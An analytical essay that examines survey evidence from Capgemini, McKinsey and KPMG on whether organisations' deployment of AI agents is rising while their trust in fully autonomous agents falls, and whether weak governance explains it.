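# AI agents in organisations: does trust fall as deployment rises, and has governance kept up?

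## What is claimed, and what trust and governance mean

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions in software, such as sending messages, editing files or changing records, with limited human input. In 2025 and 2026, companies and public bodies were starting to use agents, and consultancies and software vendors were surveying these organisations about it. The results are usually summarised as showing that organisations are adopting agents quickly while trusting them less and governing them poorly. A typical example is *Rise of agentic AI* (2025), from the consultancy Capgemini's research institute, which reported fast adoption and a fall in the share of organisations that trust fully autonomous agents, from 43% to 27% within a year.

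That summary runs together four statements, and they need different kinds of evidence:

- A: Deployment of agents is rising.
- B: Trust in autonomous agents is falling.
- C: Governance, meaning the rules and controls an organisation puts on its agents, lags behind deployment.
- D: Weak governance explains the fall in trust.

A, B and C describe a state of affairs, while D is a claim about causes. Readers easily infer D when they see the other three in one press release, and some writers state it outright. Welsh (2026), writing for the software-testing company Tricentis in *We're adopting AI faster than we trust it*, argues that organisations still believe in what AI can do and have lost confidence only because they lack the governance to let it make high-stakes decisions. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) described C in a headline as an "AI governance gap", now the common name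 for it.

A, B and C could all be true and D false. Suppose a company gives agents to its sales staff, the agents quote wrong prices to customers, and the staff stop trusting them. The company also has no policy on agents. Deployment has risen, trust has fallen and governance has lagged, but the wrong prices caused the loss of trust, and a policy document would not have corrected them. Capgemini's explanations of the fall differ from Welsh's. Capgemini Research Institute suggested that business reality had caught up with early enthusiasm and "overconfidence", while the accompanying press release, Capgemini's *Trust and human-AI collaboration set to define the next era* (2025), mentioned privacy and ethical concerns. Good evidence for D, which A, B and C do not provide, might show that trust holds up better where governance is stronger, or that it recovers after an organisation introduces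 controls. D may still be right, but Welsh ends by recommending a Tricentis product built around oversight, and Tricentis has a commercial interest in D being believed.

### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can also change something, such as a row in a database, a file or a bank balance. McKinsey's *AI agents are gaining autonomy. Is governance keeping up?* (2026) describes this as AI that can "act, not just answer". The difference matters because a person can ignore a wrong answer, but when an agent makes a wrong payment, the money has already left the account.

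Most current agents are built around a language model of the kind that also runs chatbots. The developer adds instructions, a memory and a set of tools, which are connections to other software. Given a goal, the model breaks it into steps, calls a tool to carry out one of them, and uses the result to choose the next. It repeats this until it reaches the goal or gets stuck.

Beyond this, there is little agreement on what an AI agent is. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that no consensus definition exists and lists only common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal the user sets. The related term "agentic AI" is also used inconsistently. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an article from the OECD's AI policy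 site, reserves it for systems of several coordinated agents, while Capgemini Research Institute uses the two terms interchangeably in its survey.

This makes agents hard to count. Capgemini classes Microsoft Copilot as an assistant, not an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the same product to illustrate the lowest level of agent. A company that has bought only Copilot could honestly answer yes or no when a survey asks whether it has deployed agents.

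### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent may do before a person must approve or step in. At a firm that receives a few hundred supplier invoices a month, a clerk using a chatbot might paste in an invoice, ask whether the total matches the order, and then decide whether to pay it. Capgemini's scale of autonomy has six levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars and a similar scale for telecom networks. The firm would handle the same invoice differently at each level.

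| Level | Capgemini's name | What happens to the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No agent involvement | The clerk reads it, checks it against the order and pays it. |
| 1 | AI-assisted | A fixed rule copies the total into the accounts and flags a missing order number. The same invoice always gives the same result. |
| 2 | AI-augmented decision-making | An agent compares the invoice with the order and recommends paying or querying it. The clerk decides. |
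| 3 | AI-integrated | The agent pays routine invoices from known suppliers. The clerk stays closely involved and handles the rest. |
| 4 | Independent operation | Several agents check, query and pay invoices within a budget, and pass a case to the clerk when they cannot settle it. |
| 5 | Fully autonomous | Agents run the whole process. The finance director sets the goal and monitors the results. |

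Such scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The levels also differ between scales. Feng and colleagues use five, named after the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer), so "Level 3" may mean different things in different documents.

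Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so a better agent doesn't necessarily sit higher on the scale. The same model could handle invoices at Level 2 or Level 4, depending on whether the software waits for the clerk. IMDA also distinguishes autonomy from action-space, the range of things an agent has the tools and permissions to do. An agent that sorts invoices into folders all night with nobody watching has plenty of autonomy but a tiny action-space. Another agent might have little autonomy but a large action-space because it can pay any supplier but must ask before each payment. Most managers would probably worry more about the second agent if it no longer had to ask.

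The headline figure in statement B concerns "fully autonomous" agents, the top level of Capgemini's scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. An executive can deploy many Level 2 agents and still distrust Level 5 agents, so statements A and B may be about different kinds of agents.

### Stated trust, reliance and trustworthiness

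The standard account of trust in machines comes from research on autopilots, ships' navigation and factory controls. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that work in *Trust in Automation* and defined trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent (a machine or another person) will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. They distinguished trust from reliance, which is behaviour, and connected the two using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

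The last link, between trust and use, is the weakest. An operator may trust a machine but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People also use things they do not trust. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) lists convenience, an employer's orders, the difficulty of switching and the lack of an alternative among the reasons for using a technology.

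Stated trust, reliance and trustworthiness need to be kept separate. Stated trust is the confidence in agents that people report in surveys. Reliance is what they let agents do without checking. Trustworthiness is how well an agent performs and stays within its limits, whatever people think of it. In the invoice office, the finance manager states her trust when she ticks "I trust the agent" on a survey. She relies on the agent if she lets the money go out without opening the invoices it has approved. The agent's trustworthiness depends on the share of invoices it gets right and whether it ever touches an account it was told to leave alone.

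Stated trust can be a poor guide to the other two. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that users may misjudge how trustworthy a system is, so their answers can mislead. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while those who scored low caught only 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using. I would not build much on one laboratory result, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring behaviour from a questionnaire.

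### Calibrated trust, and why a fall can be an improvement

Lee and See graphed trust against trustworthiness, with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. On the diagonal, trust matches capability, which they call calibrated trust. Overtrust is above the diagonal and leads people to rely on a machine when they should not. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did this when the navigation system malfunctioned. Nobody intervened, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust is below the diagonal and leads people to reject a machine that would have helped them, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

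In the invoice office example, the agent handles 100 invoices a month and gets 90 right. In spring the finance manager believes it gets 99 right. She says in a survey that she trusts it to work alone, and she pays whatever it approves without reading the invoices, so ten wrong payments go out each month. By autumn she has learned the true figure from suppliers' complaints. She says in the next survey that she does not trust the agent to work alone, and she now reads every invoice above £500. If eight of the ten errors are on those invoices and she catches them all, wrong payments fall to two a month. The firm is better off, even though her stated trust has fallen and the agent's accuracy has not changed.

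Her trust could also have fallen too far. If the complaints had convinced her that the agent gets half its invoices wrong, she might have gone back to doing everything by hand, and the firm would have lost a useful tool. Her survey answers would have been identical in both cases, so only measuring how often the agent is wrong would show which one had happened.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which trust is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. According to the paper, researchers therefore typically make a tool better or worse and measure whether people's reliance changes to match. A manager who distrusts all software might be right about a bad agent by luck, but would still distrust it after it improved. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) similarly describes the aim of this research as appropriate reliance rather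 than high trust for its own sake.

Capgemini blames earlier overconfidence, which implies that people used to trust agents more than their performance justified. This is plausible because people tend to over-trust a system that has been reliable so far. Singapore's digital ministry warns of this tendency, called automation bias, in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). For example, someone who has seen an agent process 99 invoices correctly is unlikely to check the hundredth. But confirming Capgemini's explanation would require a measure of how good the agents were.

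### Governance and governance maturity

Governance is the set of rules, roles, permissions, monitoring and stopping mechanisms that an organisation uses to control its agents. A definition on the website of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute is wider, and includes keeping the use of AI in line with the organisation's strategy, its values and the law. For the invoice agent, governance might mean a named person who answers for it, permission to read orders but not to edit suppliers' bank details, a log of every action and a way to switch it off. It would probably also include human approval, meaning a person's consent before an action takes effect, for payments above a set amount. IMDA recommends such checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions, but concedes that people cannot continuously oversee every agent workflow at scale. Governance can raise or lower trust. Limits on payments make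 the agent safer to rely on, but a good log may show the manager her ten wrong payments a month. Better governance would then lower her stated trust, whereas D allows only for the opposite effect.

Governance maturity is a score for how developed that governance is, and organisations usually score themselves. The idea comes from the Capability Maturity Model of the 1980s, which rated software organisations on a scale, typically of five levels, from ad hoc to continuously improving. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, repeat an old complaint about such scales, that different parts of one organisation are usually at different levels, and suggest that the format survives largely because executives find it easy to follow. In their own alternative, a higher level is not automatically better, because controls should fit the authority an organisation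 gives its AI. *The CASE Framework* (2026) observes that the agent maturity models it reviews measure whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation has adopted them, but not whether they are the right ones. *AgentStripes* (2026) found no maturity model that reports how reliable its own level assignments are, which would show whether two assessors reach the same score. These weaknesses make it hard to measure the "governance gap", the difference between how widely organisations deploy agents and how far they govern them. The two measures also can't be subtracted from each other, because deployment is a share of organisations and maturity is a score out of five.

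### Asking different people each year

Statement B is about change, and evidence of change often comes from repeated surveys, which ask similar questions of different people at different times. The second group may include different kinds of people from the first. This is a bigger concern than chance, because two random samples of 1,500 people would rarely differ by more than about four percentage points through luck alone.

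Suppose 50% of executives who are only planning to use agents trust them, compared with 20% of those already running them. In the first year, planners make up 80% of the sample, so 44% of all respondents express trust. A year later, agents have spread and the survey company recruits more people with experience of them. Planners now make up 40% of the sample, so 32% of all respondents express trust. Reported trust has fallen by 12 points, although nobody has changed their mind. Rising deployment could cause such a fall on its own by changing who is surveyed.

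A study that follows the same people removes that possibility. It also shows changes hidden by the total. For example, a net loss of 12 people in 100 might be 12 who lost trust, or 25 who lost it and 13 who gained it, and these would need different explanations. But some people drop out, and those who stay may be unusual. Following the same people also doesn't help if words change meaning, and "fully autonomous agent" may well have meant a different product to them in 2025 than in 2024. A repeated survey can still show that opinion in a population has moved, provided the organisers recruit in the same way and ask the same question each time. It cannot show that any particular executive came to trust agents less. D needs that evidence because it is about people who deployed agents, discovered that their controls were weak and changed their minds.

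## How far deployment has grown: McKinsey's and KPMG's surveys

Statement A, that organisations are deploying more agents, has the most evidence. The most useful source is the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which separates regular use from trials and large organisations from small ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,719 people in 97 countries to an online questionnaire in May and early June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% in 2025. Scaling means using agents in regular operation rather than testing them in a pilot. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

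Most of the growth at large organisations seems to have come from companies moving agents they already had out of trials. The share using agents in any way, including experiments and pilots, rose only from 70% to 73%, while the share only experimenting fell from 25% to 16%. About 59% of smaller organisations used agents in some way, almost the same as the year before.

McKinsey asked about "AI systems based on foundation models that act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot.) This fairly strict definition should exclude simple chatbots, but each respondent decided which of their company's software met it.

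The 13-point rise is too large to be chance, since random samples of about 600 people, the number from large organisations in 2026, would rarely differ by more than five or six points. A change in who answered is harder to rule out. McKinsey weights its results by each country's share of world GDP, but this doesn't correct for AI enthusiasts being more likely to respond. Also, of the 1,490 respondents who described their own use of AI at work, 72% were executives or senior managers, who may not know what their engineers run every day. But 552 people answered in both years, and Tinkoff and colleagues say in a footnote to their findings on jobs that this group's answers matched those of the full sample. They don't report the group's figures for agents, which would have been the best available check on the rise.

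Coding agents, which write and change software, are among the most widely used. About two in ten respondents, and 31% of those at large organisations, said their organisation was scaling them. The report has no 2025 figure for comparison. 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the equivalent with coding agents.

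### KPMG's quarterly series

Every quarter, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveys executives at US organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, so its figures should be comparable with McKinsey's for large organisations. The table shows the results KPMG published from early 2025 to September 2026.

| Quarter | Deployment | Piloting | What KPMG included under deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
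| Q1 2025 | 11% | 65% | Agents deployed |
| Q2 2025 | 33% | 57% | Agents deployed |
| Q3 2025 | 42% | 55% | "At least some agents" deployed |
| Q4 2025 | 26% | 62% | Agents deployed |
| Q1 2026 | 54% | 30% | Scaling or deploying (40%), orchestrating several agents (9%), developing multi-agent systems (6%) |
| Q2 2026 | 53% | 35% | Scaling (29%), orchestrating several agents (18%), developing multi-agent systems (6%) |
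| Q3 2026 | 62% | – | "Building, testing, or deploying" agents |

Reported deployment rose over the series, as statement A would predict, but not steadily. It fell from 42% to 26% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) acknowledges the fall but argues that it does not reflect what the firm sees among leading companies, which were preparing to run agents on a larger scale and had become stricter about what counts as a "true agent". The slides for the same quarter, KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), leave out the 42% and describe 26% as more than double the first quarter's 11%. In the trade press, Accounting Today's *Agentic AI deployments more than doubled over 2025* mentions the fall only below its headline. KPMG advises companies on deploying agents, so a reported fall in deployment is awkward for the firm.

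Stricter definitions may explain part of the fall, but executives who applied them in December would presumably still have applied them in March, when reported deployment doubled to 54%. Changes in the survey are a likelier cause of at least some of the movement. The January release gives the sample as 130 leaders, but its data tables show 305 answers. KPMG had begun a separate survey of banks, technology companies and asset managers that quarter, and the two sets of answers may have been mixed. That would affect the results considerably, because deployment varies widely by industry. KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026) reports that deployment in the first quarter of 2026 was 80% at technology companies, 47% at banks and 39% at asset managers and private equity firms.

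The rebound from 26% to 54% may partly reflect changes to the survey. In early 2026 KPMG made the US survey part of a new global one, increased the sample to 237, and began publishing the answers in new categories. The slides for that quarter, KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), show that the 54% is the sum of three answers, one of which is "developing" multi-agent systems, in which several agents work together. A company still building such a system may not have deployed anything, and a quarter earlier it might have described itself as piloting. Without that answer the total would still be about 49%, so the new categories can't account for the whole rise.

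KPMG's numbers also change between publications. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), the slides for the second quarter, puts the share scaling agents in the first quarter at 33% instead of 40%. The three answers would then add up to 48%, but the same slides report 55%. The March release dates the 33% deployment figure to 2024, a year too early.

The latest rise, from 53% to 62%, is the figure most often repeated. Blake (2026), in *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*, reports it under a headline about companies "now deploying" agents. KPMG itself describes the 62% as "deployment" in one place on its results page and as "building, testing, or deploying" in another. Two random samples of about 200, the size of the second-quarter survey, could differ by nine points by chance. The growth may also have come entirely from the multi-agent answer, which rose from 6% to 25%.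 If KPMG added up the same three answers as before, the other two fell from a combined 47% to 37%.

One small industry shows how unstable these results are. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports that deployment among asset managers and private equity firms rose from 24% at the end of 2025 to 39% in early 2026, then fell to 19% a few months later, with about 100 people answering each time. KPMG probably reached different firms, or respondents understood the question differently, since half the firms with agents in operation are unlikely to have withdrawn them within a quarter.

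When deployment fell at the end of 2025, trust appeared to fall with it. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025), the share of leaders who named a lack of leadership trust or buy-in as a challenge in deploying agents rose from 8% in the third quarter to 25% in the fourth. This is only a hint that deployment and trust move together rather than in opposite directions, because the same doubts about the sample apply to both measures.

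### Why adoption figures range from a few per cent to over 90%

Estimates of the share of companies using AI agents vary widely, and much of the variation comes from wording rather than from differences between companies, as McKinsey's survey shows. Across organisations of every size, between 3% and 12% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in a given business function, depending on the function. Among respondents at large organisations, about 40% said theirs was scaling agents in at least one function, and 73% said it was using them in some way. These last two figures describe the same companies in the same few weeks.

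Adoption figures depend most on whether they include pilots. In KPMG's survey for the third quarter of 2025, 42% of organisations had deployed agents and another 55% were piloting them, so counting pilots as adoption would give 97%. Headlines often blur this distinction. When KPMG reported 33% for the second quarter of 2025, CIO Dive described it as "full-scale deployment", whereas KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) uses the much weaker "at least some agents" for the next quarter's figure. That release also reports that 95% of technology departments were using agents. Since only 42% of organisations had deployed any, the 95% must either include pilots or cover only some of the organisations.

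The choice of respondents matters almost as much. In another KPMG survey, 88% of 2,500 technology executives in 27 countries said they had built agentic AI into their systems, according to *报告：88%的受访企业表示已将代理式AI融入系统之中* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报). Technology executives are the most likely to know about a company's agents, but also the most likely to call a piece of software an agent. Agentic AI "built into" a company's systems could be one feature in a purchased product.

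| Share | Who answered | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| 3% to 12% | McKinsey: organisations of all sizes, 97 countries | Scaling agents in a particular business function |
| 40% | McKinsey: organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | Scaling agents in at least one function |
| 62% | KPMG: US organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | Building, testing or deploying agents |
| 88% | KPMG: technology executives, 27 countries | Agentic AI built into the organisation's systems |

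These figures don't represent businesses in general, because most businesses are small and even McKinsey's "smaller" group includes companies with revenue of several hundred million dollars. The US Census Bureau's business survey includes small firms, but it covers AI of any kind, so a company whose only AI is a chatbot that drafts emails would count as a user. A Census figure can be lower than KPMG's because it includes small firms, even though its question is much easier to answer yes to.

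### What adoption looks like inside industrial companies

Surveys cannot show what an organisation that ticks "scaling" is doing. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about how they use AI to develop software. Seven of the companies had more than 1,000 employees. The researchers placed each company on a scale from 0 to 5 according to the most advanced practice built into its everyday work, and recorded experiments separately. They adapted the scale from an earlier framework, and its levels do not match Capgemini's.

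Seven companies were at Level 1, where developers use assistants to write, debug and explain code, and use agents occasionally or not at all. Four were at Level 2, where agents handle limited tasks such as reviewing code or analysing logs, and a person, a test or another safeguard checks the output before it goes further. One company was at Level 3, with several agents passing work to each other in products for its clients. None reported production use at Level 4, where agents would generate complete software from a general description, or at Level 5, where they would also monitor and repair it.

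Four of the companies had gone further in experiments than they were willing to go in production. One of them, which works under safety regulation, had built a set of agents that broke down possible malfunctions, rated their severity and drew up a table of requirements. The agents could do the work, but safety rules required the company to document the limits of the tool's behaviour, which it could not do for a system that may give different answers to the same question. A person still made the final evaluation.

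Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues trace the gap between experiment and production to two problems that reinforce each other. The first is that agents lack information a developer has. A company's knowledge is scattered over code, requirements and regulations that different teams maintain, its private programming languages barely appear in the models' training data, and it may have to use a smaller model on its own computers to protect confidentiality. The second is that nobody can automatically establish that the output is right. Tests catch certain faults, but a program can pass every test and still not do what its designers intended, so somebody would need to check the output even if agents had better access to information.

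People therefore check agents' work, which limits how much agents can take on. One safety-regulated company required two people to evaluate each code review. Two participants at Level 1 companies said that for complex or unusual tasks, it was quicker to write the code themselves than to examine and debug the AI's code. Where checking takes little effort, the gains can be large. At one Level 2 company, code-review agents reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours.

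This small study of software development relies on participants' accounts rather than observation, and one person spoke for each of four large companies. The researchers recruited through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI. That bias should make the companies look more advanced than average, so the absence of anything above Level 3 is more telling than it would be in a random sample.

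The evidence supports statement A well only on growth at large organisations. McKinsey found this growth using a fairly stable question, and KPMG's figures for 2026 are far above those for early 2025, even allowing generously for its changing categories. The pace from one quarter to the next is much less certain, and McKinsey found no growth in regular use among smaller organisations. If the 12 industrial companies are typical, most of the agents behind the rise work under close human review and are far from the "fully autonomous" agents in statement B.

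## Executives' trust in fully autonomous agents: Capgemini's surveys of 2024 and 2025

Statement B, that trust in autonomous agents is falling, rests largely on one comparison. Capgemini Research Institute asked executives at large organisations to rate statements about AI agents from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including "We can trust a fully autonomous AI agent for enterprise use, overall". In May and June 2024, 43% of 1,031 executives agreed that they could trust such an agent. In April 2025, 27% of 1,500 agreed. With samples of this size, a 16-point fall is far too large to be due to chance.

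The statement measures only stated trust in agents at the highest level of autonomy. News reports often omit that restriction. Digital Watch's *AI agents offer major value but trust and data gaps remain*, for example, gives the 27% as the share who trust "AI agents". When the institute asked about agents in general in the same 2025 survey, 40% expressed above-average trust.

### Two studies with different respondents

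The two results come from separate studies. The 2024 survey was about generative AI, and Capgemini Research Institute's *Harnessing the value of generative AI* (2024) had one chapter out of five on agents. The 2025 survey was entirely about agents. Both covered executives at director level or above in 14 countries, almost all at organisations with annual revenue over $1 billion, but they differed in other ways.

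| | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,031, from organisations at least exploring generative AI | 1,500, from organisations at least exploring agents |
| Their jobs | Mixed, with no function above 21% | 60% in data and AI |
| Their role with agents | Not a condition of taking part | All responsible for at least one agent project |
| Largest national group | 15% | 30% (United States) |
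| Experience of agents | 10% of organisations using them | 37% piloting or implementing them |

It is hard to tell whether these differences made the fall in trust look larger or smaller. People who run agent projects probably think better of agents than other executives do, which would make the fall look smaller than it was. But data and AI specialists may also know more about how agents go wrong, which would lower the 2025 figure even if nobody had changed their mind.

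The specialists would need to be far more sceptical than other executives to explain the whole fall. If 43% of the executives outside data and AI, who made up 40% of the sample, still agreed in 2025, then only about 16% of the specialists could have agreed for the total to be 27%. The gap between the two groups would be 27 points, even though they work at similar companies. A gap of 10 points would be easier to believe, but would account for at most six points of the fall. The institute's report does not give the two groups' answers separately, which would have settled the question.

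The larger American share is a less likely explanation, because trust also fell within a single country, the UK, from 50% to 32% according to Digital Watch. The British group was small, about 135 executives in 2025, but chance would not usually produce a fall of 18 points.

The meaning of "fully autonomous" may have changed too. In 2024 the institute defined an agent as technology that works independently and carries out complex workflows with "minimal or limited direct human oversight". Almost any agent is highly autonomous under that definition, so "fully" adds little. By 2025 its definition covered software that acts "with or without human intervention", and it had introduced the six-level scale with full autonomy at the top. An executive with that scale in mind would have been judging a more extreme form of autonomy than executives were the year before.

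The 2024 answers suggest that many respondents had only a loose idea of full autonomy. While 43% trusted fully autonomous agents, 73% agreed that humans must verify agents' decisions and intervene when necessary. These figures add up to 116%, so at least 16% of respondents must have held both views, assuming that everyone rated both statements. These people apparently didn't think that trusting a fully autonomous agent meant leaving it unchecked. Some of the later fall in trust could therefore have come from executives working out what "fully autonomous" meant.

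### The 22% and the missing 43%

The 2025 report is inconsistent about how far trust fell. The executive summary and the chart of results give 27%, but the text beside the chart and a highlighted box give 22%. Capgemini Research Institute doesn't explain the difference, which may be left over from an earlier analysis. The 27% figure is safer because it appears next to the wording of the statement and in material Capgemini published later, including the institute's infographic. If 22% were correct, the fall would be 21 percentage points.

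Capgemini Research Institute seems to have published the 43% figure for 2024 only a year later, when it had a lower figure to compare it with. The 2025 chart compares seven statements across the two years. The charts on agents in the 2024 report include six of them but omit the one about fully autonomous agents. At the time, the institute described executives as having "strong trust" in agents for specific tasks, and reported that 63% would trust one to analyse data. The 43% may well be accurate, but readers in 2024 had no way of knowing that most executives did not trust fully autonomous agents.

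### Expectations fell along with trust

Agreement with all seven statements fell between the two surveys. The table shows five of them.

| Statement | 2024 | 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can trust a fully autonomous agent for enterprise use | 43% | 27% | −16 |
| I would trust an agent to analyse and synthesise data for me | 63% | 47% | −16 |
| Agents will significantly improve customer service | 64% | 50% | −14 |
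| Agents will help us automate more of our workflows | 71% | 57% | −14 |
| Agents would help me focus on more valuable work | 64% | 52% | −12 |

Agreement with the other two statements was lower in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024, 50% of respondents agreed that they would trust an agent to send a professional email, and 57% agreed that agents' potential to improve productivity outweighs their risks.

Agreement with the last three statements in the table, which are about usefulness, fell by 12 to 14 points, nearly as much as agreement with the statements about trust. If executives had only lost trust in agents working unsupervised, their answers about usefulness should have changed little, because they could still expect agents to automate more work. Most of the change therefore looks like a less favourable view of agents in general, although 93% of the 2025 respondents still believed that organisations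 that scaled agents within a year would gain a competitive edge.

In relative terms, the share of executives who trust fully autonomous agents fell the most, by more than a third, while the shares who held the three expectations fell by about a fifth. Trust may have fallen somewhat more than the general cooling explains, but by much less than the headline implies.

Agreement with every positive statement would drop if executives had become disappointed with agents. It would also drop if the 2025 sample contained more people who were sceptical or who rarely gave high ratings. The changed meaning of "fully autonomous" would not produce such a general drop, because six of the seven statements don't use the phrase.

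Capgemini Research Institute argues that the decline in trust extends to AI more broadly. Its main evidence is that the share of organisations worried about bias in generative AI rose from 36% in 2023 to 68% in 2024. But the 68% comes from the same 2024 survey in which trust in fully autonomous agents was 43%. The rise in worry came before the fall in trust, so it isn't evidence that opinion worsened between 2024 and 2025. The institute also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that two measures of public trust in AI fell in 2024, but only by two and three points.

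### More trust among organisations that use agents

In 2025 the institute also asked respondents to rate their overall trust in AI agents from 1 ("do not trust at all") to 7 ("completely trust"), without mentioning full autonomy. 40% chose 5 or higher, 30% chose the midpoint of 4, and 30% chose 3 or lower. The institute's headline is that 60% "do not fully trust" agents, which counts everyone at the midpoint as distrustful. Only 6% chose 7, so the literal share who do not fully trust agents is 94%.

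There is no 2024 result for this question, but the institute compared organisations at different stages of deployment. In April 2025, 61% were exploring agents or preparing to experiment with them, 23% were running pilots and 14% had implemented agents. The 14% is made up of only 2% at full scale and 12% at "partial scale", where a selected group of users in one function, unit or location has access to several agents.

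Above-average trust was more common at the later stages:

- 37% among organisations exploring agents
- 44% among those piloting them
- 47% among those implementing them

ITPro's *IT leaders don't trust AI agents yet* reported both the overall fall in trust and the higher trust among organisations further along with agents, under a subheading about trust growing as projects mature. Digital Watch, describing the same research, wrote that trust had declined sharply as more companies moved from pilots to implementation. The accounts differ because ITPro was comparing organisations within one year, while Digital Watch was comparing 2024 with 2025.

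Distrust doesn't seem to shrink as organisations gain experience. About 33% of implementers appear to have below-average trust, compared with 31% of explorers. About 20% of implementers are undecided, at the midpoint, compared with 32% of explorers, and the share who trust agents is about ten points higher among implementers. So opinion divides with use, mostly towards trust. Only about 210 respondents came from implementing organisations, so the two-point difference in distrust could easily be chance, but the differences in trust and in the undecided share are probably real.

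These figures also show what the spread of deployment would do to average trust if nothing else changed. Weighting each stage's trust by its share of organisations, and dividing by 98 because the rounded shares add up to 98%, gives the overall figure:

(61 × 37% + 23 × 44% + 14 × 47%) ÷ 98 ≈ 40%

This matches the 40% who chose 5 or higher. Suppose that about a third of the exploring organisations (20 of the 61 percentage points) moved to implementing, and came to trust agents as much as current implementers do. Trust in that group would rise from 37% to 47%, raising the overall average by two points, to 42%. Since more deployment would raise average trust slightly, the 16-point fall as deployment spread must reflect lower trust among organisations at the same stage, unless a change in the respondents or in the meaning of the question produced it.

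The deployment figures should also be read with caution. The institute recontacted 901 respondents in May 2025 to check that they had meant agents rather than assistants such as ChatGPT, and the shares hardly changed. But it concedes that many organisations claiming to implement agents were using something only slightly more advanced than an assistant. It also claims that implementation rose from 4% to 14% in a year, but the 4% is an estimate. The 2024 survey found that 10% of organisations were "using" agents, and the institute assumed that this included pilots and that the split between pilots and implementation was the same as in 2025. Both surveys left out organisations with no interest in the technology, so the shares overstate how common agents were among all large companies.

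### Whether distrust came from experience

Capgemini Research Institute infers from falling trust and rising adoption that executives' distrust is "born out of experience" rather than fear or uncertainty. It is reasonable to think that use corrects inflated expectations, but experience of deploying agents cannot explain most of this fall. About 62% of the organisations exploring, piloting or implementing agents were still exploring them. If 43% of executives at those organisations had still trusted fully autonomous agents in 2025, they alone would have brought the total to 27%, so almost no executives at organisations piloting or implementing agents could have trusted them. That is hard to believe when those organisations report more trust in agents generally. Unless the change in respondents between the surveys explains the fall, trust must have dropped a long way among executives whose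 organisations had not yet run a pilot. They may have tried agents informally or heard about other companies' problems, but that is much weaker experience than the institute's conclusion suggests.

Hardly anyone had experience of fully autonomous agents. The 600 executives from business functions expected such agents to handle 2% of their processes over the next 12 months, and 4% within one to three years. Eric Pace, head of AI at Cox Communication, told the institute that fully autonomous agents were "not yet in production at scale". An executive who had watched a simpler agent make mistakes could have concluded that a fully autonomous one would be worse, but only by extrapolating.

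There is also some evidence of the uncertainty that the institute plays down. Only 53% of respondents said their organisation knew enough about agents and their capabilities, and 34% said it clearly understood where to use agents rather than other kinds of AI. The institute's web page for the report lists "limited understanding" of what agents can do among the main barriers, along with ethical concerns and a lack of transparency.

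The comparison by stage does not prove the institute wrong, because organisations that already trusted agents were probably more likely to deploy them. Suppose 60% of executives at future implementers had above-average trust before they started, and 47% had it afterwards. Experience would have lowered the share by 13 points, but it would still be higher than the explorers' 37%. The institute uses the comparison to argue that trust leads to adoption. In the same report, Susan Emerson, a senior vice president at Salesforce, which sells agents, draws a different conclusion: "Trust in agentic AI grows through experience." Following the same organisations through deployment would help to decide between these explanations, but the institute recontacted its respondents only a month later, to check their answers about adoption.

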